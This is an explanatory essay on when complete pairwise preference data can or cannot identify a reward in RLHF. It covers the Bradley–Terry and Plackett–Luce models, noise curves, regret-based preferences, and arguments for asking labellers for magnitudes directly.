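# When complete pairwise preference data fails to identify a reward, and when group comparisons help

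## What pairwise comparisons can reveal about a reward

Reward learning is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for what the system should do. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each pair. A program uses their picks to infer a reward, which is a number for how good each output is, and the system then trains to produce outputs with a high reward. For language models, this method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, credit it with several of ChatGPT's skills, such as admitting mistakes and turning down inappropriate requests.

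All of this depends on the picks containing enough information to determine the reward. They often do, but in some settings a developer could ask about every possible pair any number of times and still be unable to tell several quite different rewards apart.

### From choices to a trained system

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to modern neural networks. They showed a person two video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one to two seconds. The person marked one clip as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. If the person declined, the researchers dropped the pair. A neural network learned to predict these answers by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip and adding up the rewards. The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy, the rule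 by which the agent picks its actions, to maximise the predicted reward. They drew new clips from the policy's latest behaviour as it trained. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a question. About an hour of feedback was enough to train new behaviours such as a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-phase pipeline for language models. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples of the task. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, labellers choose between them, and the developers fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is often the same network with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting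 away from the fine-tuned model. They include the penalty partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what the labellers compared.

Rafailov and colleagues' own proposal, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model. Under the drift penalty in the final phase, the best possible policy gives each answer its old probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this gives an answer's reward as a multiple of the log of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the choices can train the policy directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler code and more stable training. But DPO still fits a reward implicitly, from the same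 choices and with the same formula, so anything about the reward that the choices don't determine remains undetermined.

Researchers use pairwise comparisons mostly because judging answers is easier than writing them. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Lambert also reports that almost everyone in practice trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer.

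### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing *a* over *b* is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If three answers A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials of those rewards are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. People then choose B over A with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. They choose C over B with probability 7.39/10.11, which is also 0.73 because the difference in reward is again 1. They choose C over A, where the difference is 2, with probability 0.88.

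The formula can also be used to calculate differences in reward from choice probabilities. The log of the odds, log(P/(1 − P)), equals the difference in reward, so a learner who knows that people choose B over A 73% of the time can conclude that B is worth 1 more than A. In practice, developers adjust the reward model until people's choices are as probable as possible under the formula, rather than calculating the difference for each pair separately.

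The model can also be wrong, because it requires the odds to multiply along a chain. If the odds are 2.72 to 1 for B over A and 2.72 to 1 for C over B, they must be 7.39 to 1 for C over A. If people chose C over A only 60% of the time, no three rewards would fit all three comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that in such cases, given unlimited data, the fit settles on the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs that people compared. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted the formula for one kind of misfit, which is that people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so no predicted probability can exceed 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

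The idea is about a century old, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces its history. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things perceives the strength of each with some random error and reports whichever seems stronger. Ernst Zermelo published what is now the Bradley–Terry formula in 1928, for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the chance of picking an item from a subset is its chance of being picked from the full set, rescaled so that the chances in the subset sum to one. Christiano and colleagues later brought the formula to deep reinforcement learning and likened their rewards to the Elo ratings of chess players.

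### Identification

If A, B and C instead have rewards of 10, 11 and 12, the differences are the same as before, and so are the choice probabilities. No number of answers could therefore show whether the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 10, 11 and 12. The answers fail to identify the reward, meaning that a different reward would produce exactly the same data.

| Rewards of A, B, C | B over A | C over B | C over A |
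|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0, 1, 5 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Stretching the rewards changes the probabilities, and so does moving C's reward away from the other two. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change them, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

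In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalise the definition. They treat a data source as a function that maps a reward to the data it would generate in the limit of infinite samples. Rewards that generate the same data form a class, and a learner can at best find the right class. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. It is harmless if every reward in the class leads to the same trained system, as when the rewards differ only by an added constant.

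Having too little data is a separate and more familiar problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives an example in which one comparison of two answers to a medical question does not determine how much the rater valued caution and how much they valued concision. More comparisons may settle this. Zhu and colleagues studied rewards that are a weighted sum of known features and proved that the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about four times the data. Noise in the answers slows learning but does not prevent it. Pukdee and colleagues find that the speed of learning depends on the margin between the outputs in a pair and on how well the comparisons connect the outputs to one another.

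Sometimes no chain of comparisons connects two groups of items. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. Such data can't show whether a given poem has a higher reward than a given program, and more comparisons of the same kind won't help. The reward is therefore not identified, but asking people to compare poems with code would fix this. Failures of identification are harder to fix when the data already include every pair.

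### What "all comparisons available" can mean

Several theorems begin by granting the learner all the pairwise data there could be. They do not all grant the same thing.

The most limited version has a single error-free answer for each pair. The n(n − 1)/2 answers for *n* outputs rank them from worst to best. All four rows of the table give the same ranking, so this data cannot distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues call these answers noiseless comparisons. They are ordinal, showing which output in a pair is better but not by how much.

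In a richer version, people answer each question repeatedly, with some randomness, until the learner knows every choice probability exactly. Unless qualified, "complete pairwise data" refers to this version. Only the first two rows of the table now look alike. Noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones because the rate at which people pick the worse output carries cardinal information about how far apart the rewards are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this benefit depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. A learner who has the wrong formula for people's errors will turn correct probabilities into incorrect reward differences. Two later negative results also assume known probabilities, one in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) and the other in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026).

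The richest pairwise dataset records every person's answer to every pair, along with who gave it. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give the example of a survey in which every user ranks all the dishes on a menu. These records contain much more than the choice probabilities. If 27% of people prefer A to B and 27% prefer B to C, a learner can tell from the records, but not from the probabilities alone, whether these are the same people. If each person answers consistently, their answers also form a ranking, which shows what they would have picked from any three or four options. Anonymous data lose all of this information because they don't record which answers came from the same person.

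So any proof that "complete" data fail to identify a reward needs a definition of "complete". Choice probabilities may distinguish rewards that error-free answers cannot, and individual records may resolve ambiguity that remains when only a population's choice probabilities are known.

### Random utility and the Plackett–Luce model

Economists and psychologists mostly use random utility models to explain why answers vary. In these models, a person's utilities for all the outputs, meaning how much the person values each one, are drawn together from a probability distribution, and the person picks the available output with the highest utility. The randomness can represent one person's changing preferences from one occasion to the next, or differences between people who each have fixed tastes, so a mixture of annotator types is also a random utility model. The two cases look the same in a dataset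 of anonymous pairwise answers.

Bradley–Terry is a member of this family. Its formula follows exactly from adding independent noise to each output's reward, where the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random draws. Gaussian noise gives Thurstone's model instead. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results when fitted to real data, so the shape of the noise distribution is perhaps not the main concern. Independence is a stronger assumption. Someone who likes one terse answer will probably like another, so the utilities of the two answers rise and fall together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues allow for this, which means the learner has to recover how the utilities vary together as well as the average utility of each output.

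The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two options. The chance that a person picks *a* as the best of a set is

P(a is best) = exp(r(a)) / (sum of exp(r(x)) over every option x in the set)

and a full ranking comes from repeating the step: pick the best, remove it, pick the best of the rest, and so on. With two options the formula is Bradley–Terry again. With rewards 0, 1 and 2, people pick C as the best of the three 67% of the time, B 24% and A 9%. The chance of the complete ranking C, B, A is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49.

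C beats B by odds of 2.72 to 1 here, as it did when they were the only two options. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, means that the ratio between two options' chances does not depend on which other options are available. According to Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, Plackett–Luce (which they call the logit model) is the only random utility model that has it. So if Plackett–Luce is true, the pairwise probabilities determine the answer probabilities for every question with more options. A learner can in principle get new information from those larger questions only when people depart from the model.

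### Comparisons of groups and comparisons by groups

"Group comparison" is a loose term that can refer to multi-option comparison, in which one person sees three or more outputs and picks the best or ranks them all. Lambert notes that this is the default interface for image generators, where the user selects one picture out of several. It is also more common in language model training than it appears from the finished datasets. For OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, a labeller ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the developers then split each ranking into pairs, as Zhu and colleagues describe. A ranking of four answers becomes six pairs. If the Plackett–Luce model holds, splitting loses only some statistical efficiency, because fitting the pairs and fitting the full rankings both converge on the right reward.

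In a group-versus-group comparison, one person compares two sets of outputs, such as two sets of four poems, judging each set as a whole. A two-second clip of a robot contains many moments, but it counts as a single output here because the person judges it as one piece of behaviour.

Either kind of comparison can come from one person or many. A company that collects pairwise choices from a thousand annotators has comparisons made by a group, but it may have no comparisons of groups. Pooling answers from many people raises separate difficulties about whose reward the learner should recover.

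Comparing two groups is similar to choosing between two lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Skalse and colleagues model a person who prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected total reward. A set of four poems resembles a lottery that draws one of the four at random. The two are equivalent if the person judges a set by the average reward of its members, but not if they judge it by its best or worst poem.

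## The case that pairwise comparisons are enough

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and one reward generates them all, complete pairwise data determine every difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. The data leave only a constant for each prompt undetermined, and that constant has no effect on the trained system. On this view, identification fails because the data are incomplete or because people's choices don't fit the model, not because answers are compared two at a time.

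### The missing constant

Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so no comparison links a request for a poem to a question about code. If a developer adds 5 to the reward of every poem and subtracts 3 from the reward of every answer about code, the choice probabilities stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards produce the same choice probabilities and the same best policy under the drift penalty.

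The second result follows from the formula for that policy:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y′ | x) exp(r(x, y′)/β) over every possible answer y′, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant f(x) to the reward of every answer multiplies both the top of the fraction and every term of Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

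For example, if three answers were equally likely before training and have rewards 0, 1 and 2, then with β = 1 the trained model gives them with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 lead to the same probabilities. A constant added to all the rewards for a prompt would matter only when choosing between outcomes that involve different prompts, such as which of two requests to serve.

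Unlike the constant, the scale of the rewards can affect the policy, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale, because a reward difference of 1 always means odds of 2.72 to 1. But a developer may not need to know the scale. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, considers a developer who limits how far the policy may drift on average instead of setting β. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive factor then does not change the best policy, so the learner needs only the relative sizes of the differences.

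### How errors reveal magnitude

Under the Bradley–Terry model, noisy choices reveal the size of reward differences because people make more mistakes when two answers are close in reward. But if an annotator pressed the wrong button 10% of the time regardless of the pair, every choice probability would be 0.9 or 0.1, and a learner could infer only the order of the rewards.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, turn this idea into a guarantee. Their method estimates the reward of a piece of behaviour by having people repeatedly compare it with a fixed alternative, then inferring the difference in reward from how often they choose each one. It collects new comparisons only when the rewards that fit the earlier answers still differ. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on these estimates with no more experience of its environment than it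 would need with the true reward. The guarantee requires that the noise curve, the function that turns a difference in reward into a choice probability, is known and never becomes too flat.

The logistic curve is nearly flat at large reward differences, which makes those differences hard to estimate. For example, differences of 5 and 6 give choice probabilities of 0.993 and 0.998, which take many answers to tell apart. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, therefore recommend comparing outputs that are fairly close in reward.

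They also point out that ordinary training data are far from complete. In a public arena where people vote on chatbots, 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 times per model. In reward modelling, by contrast, annotators usually compare each answer only once, which gives about N/2 comparisons for N answers. Estimating N separate rewards would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward models can use fewer because they predict rewards from features of the text, so similar answers share information. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way can approximate the true reward differences, provided that the reward varies smoothly with the features. A learner can therefore measure error rates even when nobody sees the same pair twice, but only by assuming that some pairs resemble others.

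### What comparisons of trajectories leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out what remains unknown about the reward when people compare an agent's behaviour. In their model, the agent moves between states and receives a reward for each transition. A trajectory's total reward is the sum of these rewards, discounted by a factor of γ per step.

If people make noisy Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length, complete data determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The data leave no additive constant undetermined, because they include comparisons between a single transition and an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero by definition.

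If people compare only whole trajectories from the agent's starting states, their comparisons can't fully determine the reward. Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. If Φ is the same for all starting states, every trajectory's total changes by the same amount, so the comparisons and the best policy stay the same. The comparisons also don't constrain the rewards for transitions the agent can never reach.

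| What people compare | What stays unknown | Can this change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments, with noise | Rewards of impossible transitions | No |
| Whole trajectories, with noise | Potential shaping with equal numbers at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions | No |
| Fragments, without errors | At least the scale and the rewards of impossible transitions; more in some environments | Yes, if actions have random results |
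| Whole trajectories, without errors | At least the scale, the same potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes, if actions have random results |

How much error-free comparisons reveal about the reward depends on the environment, because a fragment's value is the sum of its transitions' rewards. If people prefer a fragment with two coins to a fragment with one gem, then, ignoring discounting, a gem is worth less than two coins, so the order of fragments gives some information about magnitude. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments this order determines the reward up to scale, except on impossible transitions. In others, it allows any change that preserves the order of the transitions' rewards and keeps zero rewards at zero. An agent whose actions have random results may then be unable to tell whether a chance of a large gain justifies the risk of a loss.

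These results favour pairwise comparison, but they assume that the agent is trained and used in the same environment. A transition that was unreachable in training may be reachable elsewhere, and the comparisons do not constrain its reward. The results also assume that people's errors exactly follow the error model the learner uses.

### A test that the data can fail

Complete data can show that the Bradley–Terry model is false, because the model requires the odds of A beating C to equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Ten outputs have 45 pairs but only nine independent differences in reward, so the data must satisfy 36 independent constraints. If the multiplication rule holds for every three outputs, some reward fits all the data. One such reward assigns zero to one output and gives every other output the log of its odds of beating that one. The multiplication rule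 then guarantees the right probability for every remaining pair.

With finite data, the odds will never match exactly, so a test must judge whether chance could explain the mismatch. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, devise a test that needs only a fixed number of answers per pair. When people compare every pair, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of outputs and k is the number of answers per pair. Enough data to fit the model is therefore roughly enough to test it.

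This check is harder to run on typical language model data. If a dataset has only two answers for each prompt, it contains no chains of three. If one person ranks several answers, there are chains, but a single choice per pair isn't enough to estimate the odds that the check multiplies.

### The choice of noise curve

The most serious objection is that the learner can recover the magnitudes of differences only by assuming a noise curve. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) calls recovering the true reward "difficult, if not impossible" when the curve is unknown, and proposes a training algorithm that uses only the sign of each difference.

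Wang and colleagues give an example that passes the odds test. People choose X over Y 70% of the time, Y over Z 80% of the time and X over Z 90.3% of the time. The odds are 2.33, 4 and 9.33, and the third is the product of the first two. The logistic curve gives X, Y and Z rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. But a curve made of straight lines with a bend fits the same three probabilities with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

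Suppose an agent must choose between Y for certain and a gamble that gives X with probability 0.61 and Z with probability 0.39. The gamble is worth −0.02 under the first set of rewards and +0.005 under the second, so the best action depends on the curve. (The published proof reverses the two probabilities, but the argument works once they are swapped.) The disagreement is slight here but could be much larger. If the curve can be any rising function, we can infer from these three probabilities only that the gap between Y and Z is larger than the gap between X and Y. The minimum chance of X that would justify the gamble could then be anywhere between 50% and 100%.

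More outputs reduce this freedom. Kallus proves that if outputs are varied enough and one curve applies to every pair, complete data determine the reward up to its scale and a constant for each prompt, even when the curve is unknown. The proof uses the fact that along a chain of outputs A, B, C, the reward gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Suppose a second reward fits the data using a second curve. Then some rule must convert each gap under the first reward into the gap under the second, and the converted gaps must still add up along every chain. If there are enough chains with gaps of different sizes, the only increasing rule that does this is multiplication by a constant. Wang and colleagues' example has only one chain, so other rules also work.

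The odds test answers the objection much better when there are many varied outputs. If a single curve applies to all pairs and the odds multiply along a rich set of chains, that curve must be logistic, apart from its scale. With three outputs, passing the test shows only that the curve could be logistic.

The argument still depends on the assumption that a single curve applies to every pair. Two long technical answers may be hard to compare even when one is much better. Kallus assumes only that people choose the better output more than half the time, and lets the noise differ from pair to pair. Any reward that puts the outputs in the right order then fits the data, so the data generally don't identify magnitudes unless the reward has a very simple form. The odds test cannot rule out noise that varies in this way. Outputs with true rewards of 0, 1 and 5 would produce the same probabilities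 as outputs with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 if people found the third output unusually hard to judge.

Kallus also measured how much assuming the wrong curve worsens results, using simulations with a known reward. Each run used 1,000 comparisons of ten possible actions. DPO, which assumes a logistic curve, did well when the true curve was logistic and worse as the true curve moved away from it. A method that estimated the curve from the data did best throughout. A small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, using simulated preferences on 5,000 prompts, showed a similar pattern for DPO, but the methods that estimate the curve were less stable than in the simulations.

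Sun and colleagues respond to the objection differently, arguing that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order. This is correct if a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, since the sizes of the gaps between rewards don't affect which answer comes first. But they do affect a policy trained with the drift penalty. In the earlier example with β = 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 led the model to give the best answer 67% of the time. Rewards of 0, 1 and 5 have the same order but raise this to 98%.

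### What a fitted reward means when the model is false

Developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model without testing whether it holds. If it doesn't, they get the Bradley–Terry model closest to the actual preferences. Pukdee and colleagues measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another, and weight each pair by how often people compared it.

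The fitted reward therefore depends partly on how the pairs were chosen. Suppose again that people choose B over A 73% of the time, C over B 73% of the time, and C over A only 60% of the time. With the same people and the same preferences, the fitted difference between C and A is about 0.9 if all three pairs are equally common in the data, about 0.5 if the pair C and A is ten times as common as each of the others, and 2 if nobody compares C with A.

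Pukdee and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that more data does not fix this. They trained on up to 131,072 comparisons from a population that did not fit the model. The learned reward kept getting closer to the predicted target, but its choice probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for a population that fit the model.

The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if the winning and losing answers to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. An answer's reward is then the log of the ratio of its probability of being drawn as a winner to its probability of being drawn as a loser. This condition helps developers judge when the model is safe to use. They can meet it by using one generator for good answers and another for bad ones, but they break it if they make each good answer by editing a bad one.

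A reward with the wrong magnitudes might still rank the right output first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask when this happens for a Condorcet winner, an output that a majority prefers to each of the others. It doesn't always happen, because when every pair is equally common, the fitted reward ranks outputs by Borda count, the total of an output's winning percentages against all the others. Suppose 51% of people rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but A's percentages add up to 102 and B's to 149, so B gets the highest reward.

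Xiao and colleagues prove that the Condorcet winner does come first if exactly one person labels each pair. Every winning percentage is then 0 or 100, so an output that wins all its comparisons must have the highest total. They consider one label per pair realistic, since a second would double the cost, and offer the result as an explanation for why RLHF works well. They also call this success "largely incidental", because it depends on developers not paying for more labels.

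The theorem's "majority" for each pair is a single person, so the theorem guarantees only that the reward respects the recorded labels, which may not match what most people prefer. In the example above, if a different random person labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only about 26% of the time.

For developers who do collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with a single label for the majority's choice. The fitted reward then ranks outputs by how many others they beat in a majority vote. An output that beats every other, called a Condorcet winner, therefore always comes first, even if some of the others form a cycle in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. But a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same label, which discards the error rates that carried information about magnitude. When one output wins every comparison,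 the fit also keeps improving as that output's reward rises, so the size of its lead depends on when training stops.

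## The case that comparisons lack magnitude

Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of outputs, which is enough to pick the best one from a list. But deciding whether to take a risk also depends on how much could be gained or lost, and when a system can't improve every output at once, choosing what to improve depends on which improvements matter most.

In two versions of a game, winning is worth 1 and playing safe is worth 0, but losing is worth −10 in one and −0.5 in the other.

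| Version | Win | Safe | Lose | Gamble that wins half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious loss | 1 | 0 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Minor loss | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

In both versions, people prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so all three pairwise answers are the same. But an agent should refuse the gamble in the first version, where the loss is serious, and take it in the second, where the loss is minor. The gamble breaks even at a 91% chance of winning in the first version and at 33% in the second.

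A learner could infer the difference from people's mistakes if it knows the noise curve, or possibly from their answers to questions about mixed groups of outcomes. A third response is to look for goals that don't depend on magnitude. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) points out that two games with identical preferences can have different standard learning targets, and replaces these with targets defined by the preferences alone. These targets don't help the agent facing the gamble, because its best action depends on the size of the loss.

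### Counterexamples with and without chance

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this problem can prevent a learner from finding the best behaviour. They consider people who compare short, equal-length clips of an agent and always prefer the one with the higher total reward.

In the first counterexample, a safe action is worth 0, and a risky action leads to −10 half the time and a prize the other half. The risky action is worth +0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9. Each clip shows only one outcome of the risky action, so nobody compares the gamble itself with the safe action, and the answers are the same for both prizes.

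The second counterexample is deterministic. Suppose an agent can leave a building directly for a reward of −3, or walk to another room and leave from there, which takes two steps. If each of those steps has a reward of −1, the detour totals −2 and is better than leaving directly. If each has a reward of −2, the detour totals −4 and is worse. In both cases, people who compare single steps will say that the direct exit is the worst step and the others are equally good. Longer clips don't remove the problem if their length is fixed, because the detour can always be one step longer than the clip. People could tell the two cases apart by comparing the direct exit with the whole detour, but that requires clips of different lengths.

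Fixed-length clips cause another problem that noisy answers don't solve. Adding a constant to the reward for every step adds the same amount to every clip's total, so no choice probability changes. Yet the best behaviour can change if the agent affects how long the task lasts. An agent that loses 1 per step will hurry to the goal, but if it gains 1 per step it will avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be one reason researchers often make every run of a task last equally long.

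### Comparing decisions instead of outcomes

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

regret = sum over steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the highest expected total reward the agent can get from state s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a there and then behaves optimally. Regret is zero if every action in the clip was optimal, and positive otherwise. The chance of choosing a clip is a logistic function of how much lower its regret is than the other clip's.

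In the first counterexample, someone who judges by regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it led to −10, because it was the right decision. When the prize is 9, the same person prefers the safe action, even to a clip where the risky action paid off, so the answers now differ between the two cases. The general proof works the same way. Complete data contain every clip of a given length, and the clips that no other clip beats are exactly those with zero regret. Those clips show which actions are optimal in each state, so any reward that fits the data has the same optimal policies as the true reward, even if people never make mistakes.

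This solution requires more of the annotator, who must already know whether the gamble is worth taking. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that accounts for future reward but requires fewer assumptions than regret does.

Knox and colleagues tested their proposal on 50 people recruited online, who gave 1,812 usable answers about a delivery van moving around a grid. Regret predicted the answers better than total reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where random guessing scores 0.69. The experiment supports the idea that people consider where a clip leaves the agent. But because each of the van's moves had a fixed result, it doesn't test whether people prefer a good decision with an unlucky result to a bad decision with a lucky one. Both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 or more answers, but regret more often did so with fewer.

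Regret doesn't help with ordinary language model data. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), regret and total reward predict the same choices if two clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions.

### Queries as voters

A version of the problem arises for language models even when nothing is random. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat a language model as a fixed set of strategies plus a router that picks a strategy for each query. Post-training, which includes RLHF, changes only how the router matches queries to strategies. The router can't recognise every query individually, so it must treat many of them alike.

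The argument assumes that the learner has ideal data. For any query, it can ask which of two strategies gives the better answer, as often as it likes and at any time during training, and the reply is always correct. The argument then borrows from voting theory by treating each query as a voter that ranks the strategies. It doesn't depend on people disagreeing, since one perfectly consistent person could supply all the answers.

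Their simplest example has three queries and three strategies, and a model that must use the same strategy for every query. These numbers illustrate it:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, if it is nearly as good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| C, if it is barely useful | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

C comes second on every query in both cases, so the comparisons are identical. The model should use C in the first case and A in the second. Standard RLHF picks A in both, because A has the highest Borda count.

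The main theorem applies to every pretrained model and every training algorithm that uses only such comparisons. If a model has *m* strategies and far more queries than it can tell apart, there are rewards for which the best achievable model outperforms the trained one by a factor of at least order √*m*. This holds even if the rewards for each query add up to one.

Suppose a model has 100 strategies and can't tell its queries apart. Divide the queries into ten equal groups, each with a different top-ranked strategy. The algorithm uses the rankings to choose a mix of strategies, and at least one of the ten top-ranked strategies must have a probability of 10% or less in that mix. Now suppose that strategy is worth 1 on its own group's queries and the other strategies are worth almost nothing there, while every strategy is worth about 0.01 on all other queries. Tiny differences in value can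 keep all the rankings the same. The trained model then earns at most about 0.019 per query, whereas always using that group's top-ranked strategy would earn about 0.109.

Ranking *k* answers at once doesn't avoid this result, because error-free pairwise comparisons already give the complete ranking of answers for each query.

A second theorem covers noisy answers in which the chance of choosing *a* over *b* is u(a)/(u(a) + u(b)), where u is the reward. This is a Bradley–Terry model with the log of the reward in place of the reward. Multiplying all the rewards for one query by ten leaves every probability unchanged, so the learner can't tell an important query from a trivial one, and the factor can grow to the order of *m*. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, only the harmless constant for each prompt is undetermined, so whether noise solves the problem depends on which formula is true.

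Both theorems describe worst cases, with rewards chosen to defeat a particular algorithm. To argue that the problem also arises in practice, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi point to backtracking, in which a model rechecks and corrects its reasoning. Like strategy C, backtracking is often unnecessary on a given problem but useful across many. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they had the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between two correct answers, only one of which backtracked. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This evidence is limited because the judge was not a person and because, with both answers already correct, the comparisons left out backtracking's main benefit, that it can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

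### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B has better style on two other prompts, an improvement worth 0.2 on each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always select the best available model. The proof uses two models, each better on one of two prompts, and two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt. The developers prefer different models because each cares more about a different prompt. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both, and that model is the worse one for one of them.

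The argument depends on a trade-off between prompts. If training could produce a model with the best answer to every prompt, the order of the answers to each prompt would be enough to find that model. To test for a trade-off, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it started, although the average loss fell. This suggests training makes some answers worse to improve others, though some of the increase could be noise.

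They also argue against inferring magnitude from how often people make mistakes when choosing. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious misspelling to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice probabilities are almost the same even though the stakes are very different. This is a strong objection to treating mistakes as a measure of importance, since people make few mistakes whenever a difference is easy to see.

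Another of their arguments is weaker. They asked people how much various improvements were worth and found that the amounts didn't follow a logistic distribution, which they count as evidence against Bradley–Terry. But the model's logistic curve describes how choices vary for a given difference in reward, not how common large and small differences are across a dataset.

### Asking for magnitudes directly

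One remedy is to ask people how much better an answer is. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for their willingness to pay, the most they would hypothetically spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five labellers made more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Some labellers instead stated each improvement's value relative to a reference improvement.

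Their training method, CDPO, modifies DPO so that the difference between two answers' implicit rewards must match the stated amount. They prove that with complete, accurate data, fitting a reward to the amounts and maximising it selects the best available model. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person.

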